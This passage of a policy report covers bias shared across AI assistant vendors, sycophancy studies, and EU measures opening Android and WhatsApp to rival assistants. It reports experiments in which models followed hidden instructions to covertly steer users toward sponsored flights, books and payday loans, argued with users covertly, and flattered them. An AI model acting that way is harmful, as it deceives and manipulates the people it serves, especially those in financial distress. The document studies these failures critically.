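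They worry that people would lose the small freedoms they still have online. A traveller who has stayed in an Airbnb can arrange the next visit directly with the owner, and a shopper can read reviews on several sites. Someone who leaves all this to a platform's agent no longer sees the alternatives. After years of use, the agent would also have collected intimate details about its user, which would make its advice more persuasive.

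An advocate could work against the platforms. It could collect posts from several social networks and show them without the advertisements, or create a group chat across messaging services, so people would lose less by leaving any one of them. It could also watch for unfair treatment by a shop or booking site and take the user's business elsewhere.

Kapoor and colleagues want broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own. A small company can already build an advocate on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the company would be in trouble if the vendor changed its strategy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are safer in that respect. But Meta and Google might use their licences to stop advocates from taking business away from them, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules. Kapoor and colleagues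 therefore want democracies to fund public alternatives.

They also call for open standards on interoperability and safety, so that agents from different vendors can deal with one another and prove that they meet certain requirements. Finally, they call for market regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competing agents, for instance by blocking them from apps and websites.

This programme goes much further than a choice of model because it would also replace the company that writes the instructions, which the experiments on sponsorship suggest is necessary. But Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to ensure that an agent serves its user faithfully, and that a company selling advocates could later give in to the same profit motives as the platforms. Choice also creates no legal duty of loyalty, so the user's main protection would still be the ability to switch, which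 helps little if every alternative has the same bias.

### Models resemble one another

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether different models make different mistakes. They compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, looking at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The pairs agreed 60 percent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

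Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Most people want a good assistant, so they will be choosing among the models whose mistakes are most alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

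There is some evidence that models share slants as well as mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires and found a strong cluster on the libertarian left. Hall has criticised such questionnaires because people do not use chatbots that way. His own method showed larger differences between vendors, though it also put most models on the same side.

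Commercial bias can also be nearly universal. Maier and colleagues repeated part of the sponsorship research with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. In one test, the user was in financial distress and the model had hidden instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short loans at very high interest. The OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 96 percent of theirs, so switching among these models would hardly have helped that user.

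A simple calculation shows how similarity between vendors limits the benefit of having many of them. Suppose n vendors have equal shares of the users. Each vendor's slant on an issue is a number, with zero for neutral and positive and negative values for opposite sides. A vendor is equally likely to lean either way, and its slant has variance s², which measures how large slants tend to be. The correlation between any two vendors' slants is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

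To find the variance of the average slant, add n terms of s² for the individual vendors and n(n − 1) terms of rs² for the pairs, then divide by n². This gives:

Variance of the average slant = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

With four unrelated vendors, the variance falls to 0.25 s² because slants in opposite directions partly cancel out. If the four vendors' slants have a correlation of 0.6, the variance is s²(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6), or 0.70 s². The typical size of the average slant is the square root of the variance, so in this case it shrinks by only about 16 percent. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s² for other cases.

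| Number of vendors | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

When r is 0.6, going from four vendors to ten reduces the variance only slightly, and no number of vendors can bring it below 0.60 s². This remaining variance comes from the slant that all vendors share, perhaps because they trained on much the same text. These figures also assume that users are split equally among vendors, which is optimistic. If one vendor had 70 percent of users and three others had 10 percent each, the variance would be 0.81 s².

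The 0.6 used for r is only an illustration. The 60 percent agreement that Kim and colleagues found is a different quantity and can't be used as r. The right value of r probably depends on the kind of bias. It would be high for the payday loans, where nearly every model failed, and lower for the sponsored flights, where rates ranged from 28 to 83 percent.

The calculation also concerns the public as a whole, while an individual who uses one assistant still gets that vendor's full slant. Having four vendors gives some protection against a single company moving everyone in the same direction, which was Fukuyama's main worry about platforms. Individuals benefit only if they can find a vendor whose slant is smaller or suits them better, and even then they still get the slant that all the vendors share.

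### One model behind several brands

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. A person who switches from Android to an iPhone because they distrust Gemini may therefore still be using models based on it.

The choice of model affects some types of bias more than others. Apple writes Siri AI's instructions, so Siri AI would not inherit any instruction Google had given its own assistant to promote Google's products. But it could inherit a political slant or a tendency to flatter if these came from the training of the Gemini models and Apple did not remove them.

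In the calculation above, n should therefore be the number of separate models, not brands. If four brands with equal shares ran on two models, two brands on each, the variance at a correlation of 0.6 would be 0.80 s² instead of 0.70 s².

Apple and Google announced their agreement, but users may not always know about such links. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Such a close match suggests a common origin but does not prove one.

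Disclosure would be a partial answer, because it would not add models to choose from. Kapoor and colleagues propose, among other standards, credentials that would state which model an agent runs on and who is responsible for it. With that information, someone leaving ChatGPT could avoid paying another company for the same OpenAI model.

### People may choose the model that flatters them

Letting users choose a model protects them from flattery only if they choose one that doesn't flatter them. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots were labelled only as models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

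These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that vendors need to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves.

The figure can also support the opposite conclusion, because 45.4 percent picked a chatbot that did not flatter them. The effect of choice on sycophancy depends on what the platform would otherwise offer. If its only assistant were sycophantic, a choice would let nearly half of these users avoid flattery, but if that assistant were neutral, a choice would expose more than half of them to it. The participants also decided after three exchanges with each chatbot, too soon to notice any effect on their friendships.

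*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports more mixed preferences. Participants in its user studies talked to one of four models: ordinary, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or designed to be objective. They rated the objective model lowest for respect and satisfaction, but the ordinary model had the highest average ratings for satisfaction and trust. Flattery didn't prolong conversations, which averaged about three and a half exchanges in every group. People seem to dislike coldness more consistently than they seek praise, so a vendor might be able to compete with a model that is friendly and honest.

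Letting users choose a model by its political views raises a similar problem. Hall told Harrison that offering models with different views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. He also asked whether it is good for people if the AI they choose "only tells you things you already believe". In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall considers whether the result would be healthy competition between informed political views or a media system controlled by billionaires. The number of vendors alone does not determine the outcome, because several companies could compete honestly or each could flatter a different part of the electorate.

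### Leaving a biased vendor and comparing answers

Supporters of choice can reply that vendors have to worry about losing customers. Velez and colleagues found some evidence for this. People whose chatbot had covertly argued with them rated it as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But the differences were only 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and people used the chatbot about as much as before. If a vendor made its chatbot argue harder, the chatbot would be more persuasive, but its bias would also be easier to detect.

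Users were much worse at detecting commercial steering. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, only 15 percent of people noticed any bias, and 41 percent chose a sponsored book. Most people who had decided to keep their book still kept it after learning which books were sponsored. The threat of losing customers cannot restrain a vendor if those customers see nothing wrong, and whether dissatisfied customers switch is a separate question.

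Users can compare answers from different assistants without first noticing a bias. If two assistants recommend different flights, the user has a reason to check the prices. Agreement is less informative, since two good models often make the same mistake. Asking one model to judge another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They overrated models from their own company especially.

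Asking a better question can help users more than consulting a second assistant. Maier and colleagues had users request a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, using about thirty tokens, the word fragments that models process. This reduced sponsored flight recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in the ten open-weight models, and from 53 percent to zero in the two from OpenAI. The table puts prices side by side, which makes an expensive recommendation hard to justify. But users have to know to ask for the table and suspect that they need it. Maier and colleagues also doubt that comparison shopping would protect someone in financial distress from a harmful loan, and think that only safety training of the model can.

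Auditors could do some of the comparing for everyone. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes. The Times did something similar with Grok, but published its results only after the changes had reached users. Auditors would have to repeat their tests whenever a vendor updated its instructions. They would also have to test each assistant as users receive it, because testing the model alone would miss whatever the platform had added.

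## What a platform must open before a rival assistant can work

Replacing the whole assistant, rather than just its model, also removes the platform owner's hidden instructions. But on a phone, a rival assistant depends on the operating system for almost everything it does, including detecting its wake word, reading messages, pressing buttons in other apps and working after the screen turns off. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified which of these abilities Google must give Gemini's competitors on Android. Its decision is also a useful technical description of what a full choice of assistant requires.

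### The duty and its exception

The decision is based on Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system or a virtual assistant must give other companies effective access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Google must therefore give competitors the same access that Gemini has on Android, but no more.

The article's one exception is that a gatekeeper may take measures to stop outside products from compromising the integrity of its operating system, assistant or device. The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper has to justify them.

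The Commission read this exception narrowly in a 2025 decision on how other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones, connect to iPhones. In Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the competition law specialist Alba Ribera Martínez writes that the Commission did not accept cybersecurity and data protection as separate grounds, because EU legislators had considered and rejected them. Apple also could not refuse access just because it distrusted other companies, since nobody outside Apple could verify that judgment. The Google decision is more lenient and lets Google require certification for five of the features it covers. Ribera Martínez thinks this is probably because the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than connected devices.

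The Commission used a specification procedure, which gives it six months to spell out how a gatekeeper must meet an existing duty. It opened the case on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures for comment on 27 April (European Commission, *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*). The result is legally binding. But the procedure does not examine whether Google has broken the law, so it cannot end in a fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

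### Calling the assistant

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A on the decision, lists 11 features in four groups. Two of them concern invocation, the ways a user calls an assistant.

Holding down the home button, or the navigation bar that replaces it on many phones, currently opens Gemini or Circle to Search, Google's tool for looking up whatever is on the screen. The gesture also gives Google's tool the contents of the screen, so someone reading a foreign menu can ask for a translation without copying any text. A rival opened from its icon doesn't get those contents. Google will have to let the same gesture open other companies' services and give them the same information.

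The second feature is the wake word, such as "Hey Google". Listening for it with the phone's main processor would drain the battery, so Android uses a small sound model on a low-power chip called a digital signal processor. When that model detects a probable match, it triggers a second check before the assistant starts. Google has not let rivals use this chip, so their assistants cannot respond to a wake word in the same way when the screen is off. The decision requires Google to let rivals install their own sound models, which must also work in standby and battery-saving mode.

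Google must eventually let several wake words work at once, so that a user could call one assistant for directions and another for shopping. The chip may limit how many can work at once. In Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, an analysis of the April draft, Ribera Martínez explains that such chips have little memory and can run few tasks in parallel. The draft allowed for hardware limits on the number of wake words but set no minimum, so Google could have argued that a phone could hold only one or two.

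### Reading what the user is doing

Three features give an assistant context, the information it needs to understand a request. One is central access to data that apps store on the phone. Android apps can put information in a shared database called AppSearch for an assistant to search. Only the phone's default assistant can use it, and only one company can hold that role at a time. If Gemini is the default, a rival would have to connect to each app separately. Google must open the database to rivals while Gemini continues to use it.

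An assistant will see only data that an app's developer has stored on the phone and that both the developer and the user have agreed to share. If a messaging service kept its data out of AppSearch, neither Gemini nor rival assistants would see it.

Another feature is context-aware intelligence, which lets an assistant offer help before the user asks. Google's version, Magic Cue, can show a flight number from the user's email when their partner asks about it in a message. To do the same, a rival needs the information on the screen and from the phone's sensors, the computing power to interpret it in the background, and a place on the screen to show its suggestion. Google must provide all three if the user consents.

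The last of the three is ambient data, the live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant can use it to identify an object in front of the camera or to guide someone through a settings menu as they tap. Rivals must get the same streams as Google's services, under the same rules on consent and on making users aware of the recording. However, Ribera Martínez notes that Android has allowed only one app at a time to use the fastest form of microphone capture, and that simultaneous access could slow some apps down and create new privacy risks.

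### Acting in apps and changing settings

An assistant can act inside another app in two ways. In structured integration, the app's developer publishes a list of tasks, such as "send a message" or "schedule a meeting", and the assistant requests one by name. Android's system for this is App Functions. Developers decide which tasks to offer, but Google has let only its own assistants request them. It must now let rivals do so too. The decision also covers tasks in eight of Google's own apps: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Without access to those tasks, a rival would be of limited use to anyone who keeps their email and appointments with Google.

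Screen automation lets an assistant use an app without a list of tasks. The assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window, looks at the screen and imitates the user's taps and typing, while the user does something else on the phone. For example, it could read a shopping list in one app and order each item in a supermarket's app. Android's version, Computer Control, can currently be used only by Google's services.

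Structured requests are more reliable because the app's developer has defined what each one does. Screen automation works in more apps, including those whose developers offer no structured requests, but a redesigned menu can cause errors. An assistant with only one of the two would either fail in many apps or make more mistakes.

The third action feature covers the phone's settings. Gemini can change the brightness, turn off Bluetooth, pause music or switch on "do not disturb" mode, and Google must give other assistants the same control. People ask for these small conveniences often, and someone who has to return to Gemini for each of them may stop using the rival.

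### Computing resources

The remaining three features concern the phone's computing power. Android phones can come with small AI models, including Gemini Nano, that run on the phone. They answer faster than a model in a data centre, work without an internet connection and let data stay on the device. Other companies can already use these models for tasks such as summarising text and recognising speech, but they have no guarantee of the speed that Google's own services get. The decision requires Google to give them the same access as its own services.

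Rivals must also be able to install their own models on the phone, run them under the same hardware conditions as Google's, and offer them to other apps. This matters for vendor bias because a rival assistant that relied on Gemini Nano for quick answers would give its users answers shaped partly by Google's training, under another company's name.

Background running is the least visible of the 11 features. To save power and memory, Android restricts what apps may do when the user isn't looking at them. But an assistant that orders groceries or waits for a reply needs to keep running for minutes or hours after the user puts the phone away. Google must apply the same transparent rules to other companies' apps as to its own.

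All of these resources are on the phone. Ribera Martínez pointed out that the draft did not deal with the cloud infrastructure behind much of an assistant's performance, and the final decision's list of features does not include it either. A small vendor could get access to every feature on the list and still be slower than Gemini because it has fewer servers.

### The general terms and the deadlines

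Some conditions apply to every feature. Google must provide the features free, on phones from other manufacturers as well as its own, and cannot pass the engineering work on to those manufacturers. The features must be as effective for rivals as they are for Google. Google may not require complicated settings or add extra steps for users. It also may not restrict a feature to the default assistant, as it now does with AppSearch, which keeps rivals from using it. Developers must receive full documentation, technical help and a chance to test the features before release.

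When Google adds a new function to one of the 11 features, it must make that function available to rivals at the same time as to its own services. Without this requirement, Google could comply in August and give Gemini an advantage again in September. The requirement does not cover entirely new features, although the general duty in Article 6(7) still applies to those.

Google must make the changes in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several wake words work at once. The April draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of the features, so rivals will wait seven months longer than they might have expected.

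Giving rival assistants the access they need on every phone may be difficult. When the Digital Markets Act required Google to offer users a choice of browser and search engine, the company argued that it did not control how manufacturers introduced the choice screen. Ribera Martínez notes that full implementation came a year late, and expects that Google could make a similar argument about assistants. Manufacturers are still allowed to customise Android, as long as they do not impede rivals' access.

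### The flight message, one closed feature at a time

The earlier example of the changed flight shows how much these features depend on one another. Suppose the user is driving, with a map on the phone's screen, and asks a rival assistant to find the airline's new flight time in their unread messages and send it to the friend.

| Step | Feature needed | Result if Google kept it closed |
|---|---|---|
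| The user says the rival's wake phrase | Always-on wake word | The user must pick up the phone and open the app |
| The rival finds the airline's message | Central access to app data | The user must find the message and share it |
| The rival keeps working behind the map | Background running | Android may stop the rival before it finishes |
| The rival sends the new time to the friend | Structured integration | The user must copy the answer and send it |

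Any one of these failures would defeat the purpose of asking, since the user is driving. Gemini would complete the same request, and most people would conclude that it was the better assistant. They couldn't tell that the rival's model had understood the request.

Some features can replace others. If structured integration were closed, the rival could use screen automation to open the messaging app and type the message. It could also read the inbox that way if AppSearch were closed. No other feature on the list can replace the wake word or background running. A failure in the background is perhaps the worst of the four failures, because the user may assume the friend has the new time when Android has stopped the assistant.

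Features that work slightly worse for rivals can hurt them nearly as much as features that are closed to them. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 99 percent of the time for Gemini and 95 percent of the time for the rival, and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. Gemini would complete the task 96 percent of the time (0.99⁴) and the rival 81 percent (0.95⁴), so a four-point gap at each step becomes a 15-point gap for the whole task. The requirement that access be equally effective therefore matters as much as access itself.

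### The economic case for acting early

Fiona Scott Morton, an economist and senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) for intervening before anyone has a monopoly. Her argument starts from the fact that most people carry one phone. About 60 percent of European mobile users have an Android device, and a company that wants to offer them an assistant has to reach them through Google's operating system. If rival assistants work badly on Android, Google gains users even if its own assistant is no better.

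Google can then learn from those users' requests, improve Gemini and attract more people, while rivals with fewer users learn less. Beyond some point the market tips, meaning the leader's advantage grows by itself and competitors can no longer catch up. Scott Morton thinks this could happen soon because AI develops so quickly.

Scott Morton's main evidence is the history of Google Search. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive agreements that made it the default search engine. Google paid Apple about 36 percent of the revenue from searches on Apple's devices for default status. The agreements deprived other search engines of the queries they needed to improve. American and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search. Scott Morton thinks they largely failed, and she concludes that preventing a monopoly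 takes fewer resources than trying to undo one.

The parallel is imperfect, as Scott Morton partly acknowledges. Google's search rivals at the time of its exclusive agreements included Yahoo and Bing, whereas Gemini competes with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which she accepts is arguably stronger competition. She also writes that it is unclear how, or even whether, Google will try to shut rivals out. ChatGPT became popular without any of the 11 features, but mainly as a place to ask questions. That success is weak evidence that an assistant can compete at sending messages and ordering food when only Gemini can operate the apps.

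Scott Morton also expects the decision to encourage investment. According to figures she cites from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, American companies receive 61 percent of global funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6 percent. A start-up that can be sure of reaching Android users in Europe is a safer investment than one that depends on Google's permission. However, the decision gives OpenAI the same access as a new company in Lyon, so it may increase competition on European phones without adding many European companies.

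The decision does not apply to iPhones, and Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate the agreement under which Apple bases its models on Gemini. If the agreement closed the iPhone to other vendors, rivals would lose both main routes to mobile users. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton finds this figure hard to interpret because Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year over search and could easily raise that amount to offset the AI payment. She argues that Article 6(7) already applies to Siri, so if Siri uses a Gemini model to operate an iPhone's features, competing models must have access to those features too. Apple has so far avoided the question by not offering Siri AI on iPhones in the EU.

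### Whether the Commission is redesigning Android

Apple objected to the April draft, which concerned a competitor's product, because the Commission could later impose similar terms on the iPhone. In its comments of 13 May, Apple (2026) accused the Commission of redesigning an operating system after less than three months of work and replacing the judgment of Google's engineers with its own. Much of the document covers security objections, but Apple also argued that the draft went beyond Article 6(7), which covers existing features that a gatekeeper's own services use. According to Apple, the draft required new functions and supported uses that Google itself did not pursue.

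Requiring several wake words at once illustrates the difficulty. Android lets Google's services listen for their own names, but no Google service needs the phone to listen for five companies' assistants. Apple would call this a new capability. The Commission could reply that a rival has equal access only if it can listen while Google does, and that "Hey Google" would otherwise remain the wake word on most phones. The later deadline suggests the Commission accepted that this feature needs more engineering than the others.

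In Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), technology blogger John Gruber makes a similar complaint about the final decision. He argues that it turns rival assistants from apps into part of the system software and describes a different operating system from the one Google designed. He compares the result to personal computers, where many people have no idea which programs are running in the background. Gruber is wrong that Google may not vet assistants, since the decision allows certification for five features, but he is right about how deep the access goes.

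Apple instead proposed a form of brokered access, with an AI agent inside the operating system as the broker. Apple argued that vendors could still compete on the quality of their AI. In the flight example, however, the platform's owner would control the broker, and the rival would look incompetent if the broker misunderstood the request or released the wrong message. Brokered access could satisfy the requirement of equal effectiveness only if the owner's assistant had to use the same broker and got no better service from it.

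Gruber's more practical objection is that the new features may go unused. Apple built a complex set of tools to let other companies run their own browser engines, the software that displays web pages, on iPhones in the EU. According to Gruber, no company has released one, because the EU alone is too small a market to justify the work. He thinks the same will most likely happen with assistants.

Some smaller developers already want this access. The Commission consulted Home Assistant, which develops open-source software for controlling household devices, and its *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026) welcomes access to wake words, sensors and screen automation. The large vendors also have more to gain than browser makers did, because an assistant that can't act on a phone lacks much of what Gemini offers, while a browser with Apple's engine still displays web pages. OpenAI and Anthropic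 will have to decide before August 2027 whether that makes it commercially worthwhile to build a version for Android phones in one region.

### Whether rivals would free-ride on Google's investment

Google spent years developing Android and its AI features, and the decision lets competitors use them for free. Apple argued that this creates a serious risk of free-riding, in which companies benefit from technology they neither paid for nor have to answer for when it fails. It pointed in particular to on-device models, which it said cost billions of dollars to develop. A platform's owner has less reason to make improvements if competitors receive them the day they appear. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, warned that the draft would reduce incentives to innovate across Android and impose "de facto public utility regulation" on Google.

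The final terms make this less serious than it sounds. Rivals get Gemini Nano, which Google had already opened to other developers, and the ability to use the phone's microphone, screen and apps. They do not get the large Gemini models that run in Google's data centres. Google can still compete by offering a better model and earn money from Android through its app store, search engine and advertising. More capable assistants may also make Android phones more attractive.

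The incentive problem remains for operating system features. If Google develops better screen automation, Gemini will gain no lead over its competitors in Europe. Gruber therefore expects new AI features to reach European Android phones late or never, because Google will not delay them elsewhere while it prepares them for rivals. Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones makes that prediction plausible. Google could also put Gemini and its rivals on equal terms by reducing what Gemini can do in the EU, but Gruber doubts that the decision permits this, and removing features that people already use would be unpopular.

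Supporters and critics disagree mainly about who would produce the next improvements. Scott Morton expects them to come from companies that currently can't reach users, so she accepts a smaller reward for Google in exchange for a larger potential market for everyone else. Apple and ITIF expect them to come from the platform's owner. Neither side has measured the effect for AI assistants. Measuring it would require comparing features and new entrants in Europe with those in countries without such a rule, and that comparison can't begin until the features open in 2027.

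### Requiring results instead of interfaces

The Commission changed how it described Google's obligations between April and July. The draft often named the technical means Google had to use. For wake words, it told Google to create an interface, or open an existing one, through which developers could register their sound models. The final decision requires only that developers be able to register, store and retrieve a model. The draft would also have let outside models use the same privileged interfaces as AICore, the Android component that runs Google's on-device models, or equivalent ones. The final decision instead requires access to the same functions, except those available only to internal parts of the operating system.

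Requiring a result lets Google's engineers choose how to achieve it, which partly answers the complaint that the Commission is designing Android. It also prevents Google from complying with an interface that works badly. A technical instruction written in 2026, by contrast, might be out of date by the time Android 18 appears.

But results are harder to check than interfaces. An interface is fixed and has published documentation, so any developer can send it a request, compare the response with the documentation and report a discrepancy. Ribera Martínez argues that the Commission has to test how phones behave to check a result, and establish whether a rival gets what Gemini gets. Google could meet the requirement through a well-documented public tool or through an obscure system call that few developers would find and might change without notice. The decision still requires documented interfaces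 where they are relevant, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Even if a platform cooperates fully, it is hard to measure whether a rival assistant gets equal treatment. In its decision on Apple's connected devices, the Commission set figures for the speed and delay of a wireless connection. Ribera Martínez found few such figures in the draft for Android. If tests showed that a rival took two seconds longer than Gemini to answer, the cause could be that Android gives Gemini priority on the processor, that the rival's model is less efficient, or that several apps are competing for the same chip. Ribera Martínez cites computer science research showing that tasks sharing a chip can slow down unequally even when they have the same formal rights to use it, and that the cause is hard to establish.

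Outsiders will also see less of Google's progress. Under the draft, Google would have supplied publishable versions of five kinds of report, including monthly ones. Now it must do so only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others. Ribera Martínez describes this as a change from fire alarms to police patrols, a distinction from a 1984 paper by political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. With fire alarms, the people affected notice a problem and alert the regulator, whereas with patrols the regulator has to look for problems itself. She doubts that the Commission has enough staff for patrols.

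Rivals will still be able to detect some problems. They can test the features before release and will notice if their assistants stop in the background or miss their wake words. But they can't see how Android treats Gemini internally, so they may not be able to prove that Google favors it. Published benchmarks for ordinary tasks, such as the flight message, would help. Anyone could run the same request through Gemini and a rival on the same phone and record how often each succeeded and how long it took.

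### Google's challenge in court

The Commission published 32 pages of measures in July and promised to publish the decision containing its reasoning. That decision had not yet appeared when Ribera Martínez wrote on 22 July. It should show how the Commission justified the parts of the measures that Apple considers beyond Article 6(7).

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as T-639/26. Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google considers Android already open to other services.

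Google had explained that last claim in July in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, where it maintained that AI assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. The Commission's complaint is mainly about assistants that users install themselves. Both descriptions can be accurate. A vendor that reaches an agreement with a phone maker may get deep access on that company's phones, but then the phone maker has chosen the assistant instead of the user.

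Under EU law, bringing such a case does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it. Google therefore has to prepare Android 18 assuming the order stands, and the August 2027 deadline may well come before the court rules.

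## How refusals, fees and defaults limit the choice

The Android decision lists features that Google must open, but a platform's owner can also keep rivals out by refusing to deal with them or by charging more than they can afford. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, tried refusing rivals and then charging them a fee within five months. If the law forbids both tactics, the owner can still make its own assistant the default and count on most people never changing it.

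### Meta's ban and its replacement

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which an airline might use to send boarding passes. AI companies used it to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta changed its terms on 15 October 2025, affecting assistants including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Spain's Luzia.

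The new terms banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface if AI was the main thing a company offered there. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer customers, because the AI only supported its business. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. That left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

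On 4 March 2026, Meta readmitted rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). A fee can work like a ban. In a hypothetical case, if a platform charged five euro cents per reply and a user received 20 replies a day, the vendor would owe €30 a month for that user. Many people pay less than that for an AI subscription, and most users of assistants pay nothing.

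On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

### Why the Commission did not wait

The order is an interim measure, a temporary instruction the Commission can issue during an investigation. To issue one, the Commission must show that the company appears to have broken competition law and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

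EU law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that Meta appears to have dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area (EEA) since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe explains that this finding is based on how many people use WhatsApp and how hard it is to leave an app that one's friends use.

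Meta's apparent abuse was refusing access to an interface that it had developed for outside companies and had already opened to them. According to Steptoe, this history makes the case easier for the Commission. When a dominant company refuses access for the first time, the Commission generally has to show that competitors cannot do without it, but the standard is lower when the company withdraws access it once gave voluntarily. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend partly on whether assistants need WhatsApp, and ChatGPT's success outside WhatsApp will probably help Meta on that point.

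This distinction makes a platform that never admits rival assistants legally safer than one that admits them and later removes them, so a cautious company might keep new interfaces closed from the start. The Digital Markets Act can require access that a platform never offered, as it does on Android. But its rule for messaging services covers rival messaging companies, and Steptoe thinks none of the Act's duties properly fits AI assistants on WhatsApp.

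The argument about irreparable harm resembles Scott Morton's argument about tipping. Assistants are still competing for their first users, and a popular messaging app is one of the main ways to reach them. If small vendors lost access to WhatsApp for the years an investigation can take, some might close, and a ruling against Meta would not bring them back. This is a forecast, and the Commission could not wait to see whether it came true without risking the harm it wanted to prevent.

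### Technical load and free access for large rivals

According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected three of Meta's arguments in the full decision it published on 20 October 2026. Meta had argued that technical pressures justified excluding the assistants, that assistants did not need WhatsApp, and that the fee had given them meaningful access again.

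The ban was also a poor way to reduce load. It depended on whether AI was a company's main product, so a large retailer's chatbot could keep sending millions of messages while an assistant with a few hundred users had to leave. Meta could instead have limited the number of messages or charged what it cost to carry them.

Meta's other complaint is harder to dismiss. It said the Commission had let OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, subsidised by the European businesses that pay for it (ABC News, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The restored terms include free service messages, which are replies to a customer who has written first. Assistants mostly send these replies, so they could use the interface heavily and pay almost nothing.

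However, the complaints that led to the investigation came from much smaller companies. GDN Online names the developer of the Poke.com assistant, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. OpenAI could pay a fee to gain users, while a start-up might have to leave. A charge based on Meta's actual costs, with an exemption for small vendors, would deal with the subsidy without shutting them out. Charging Meta AI the same fee would improve fairness less than it seems, because Meta would be paying itself. The interim order doesn't settle these issues, as it is meant only to restore the earlier terms while the Commission investigates.

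### Italy, Brazil and the appeal

Italy's competition authority began proceedings for interim measures on 25 November 2025 and imposed them in December. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* reports that WhatsApp has 37 million users in Italy. The Commission initially left Italy out of its case to avoid duplicating the Italian authority's work, then added it in April 2026. Brazil's authority suspended the ban there in January, with daily fines of 250,000 reais to enforce the suspension. The three authorities reached similar provisional conclusions, but all applied the low standard of proof that interim measures require.

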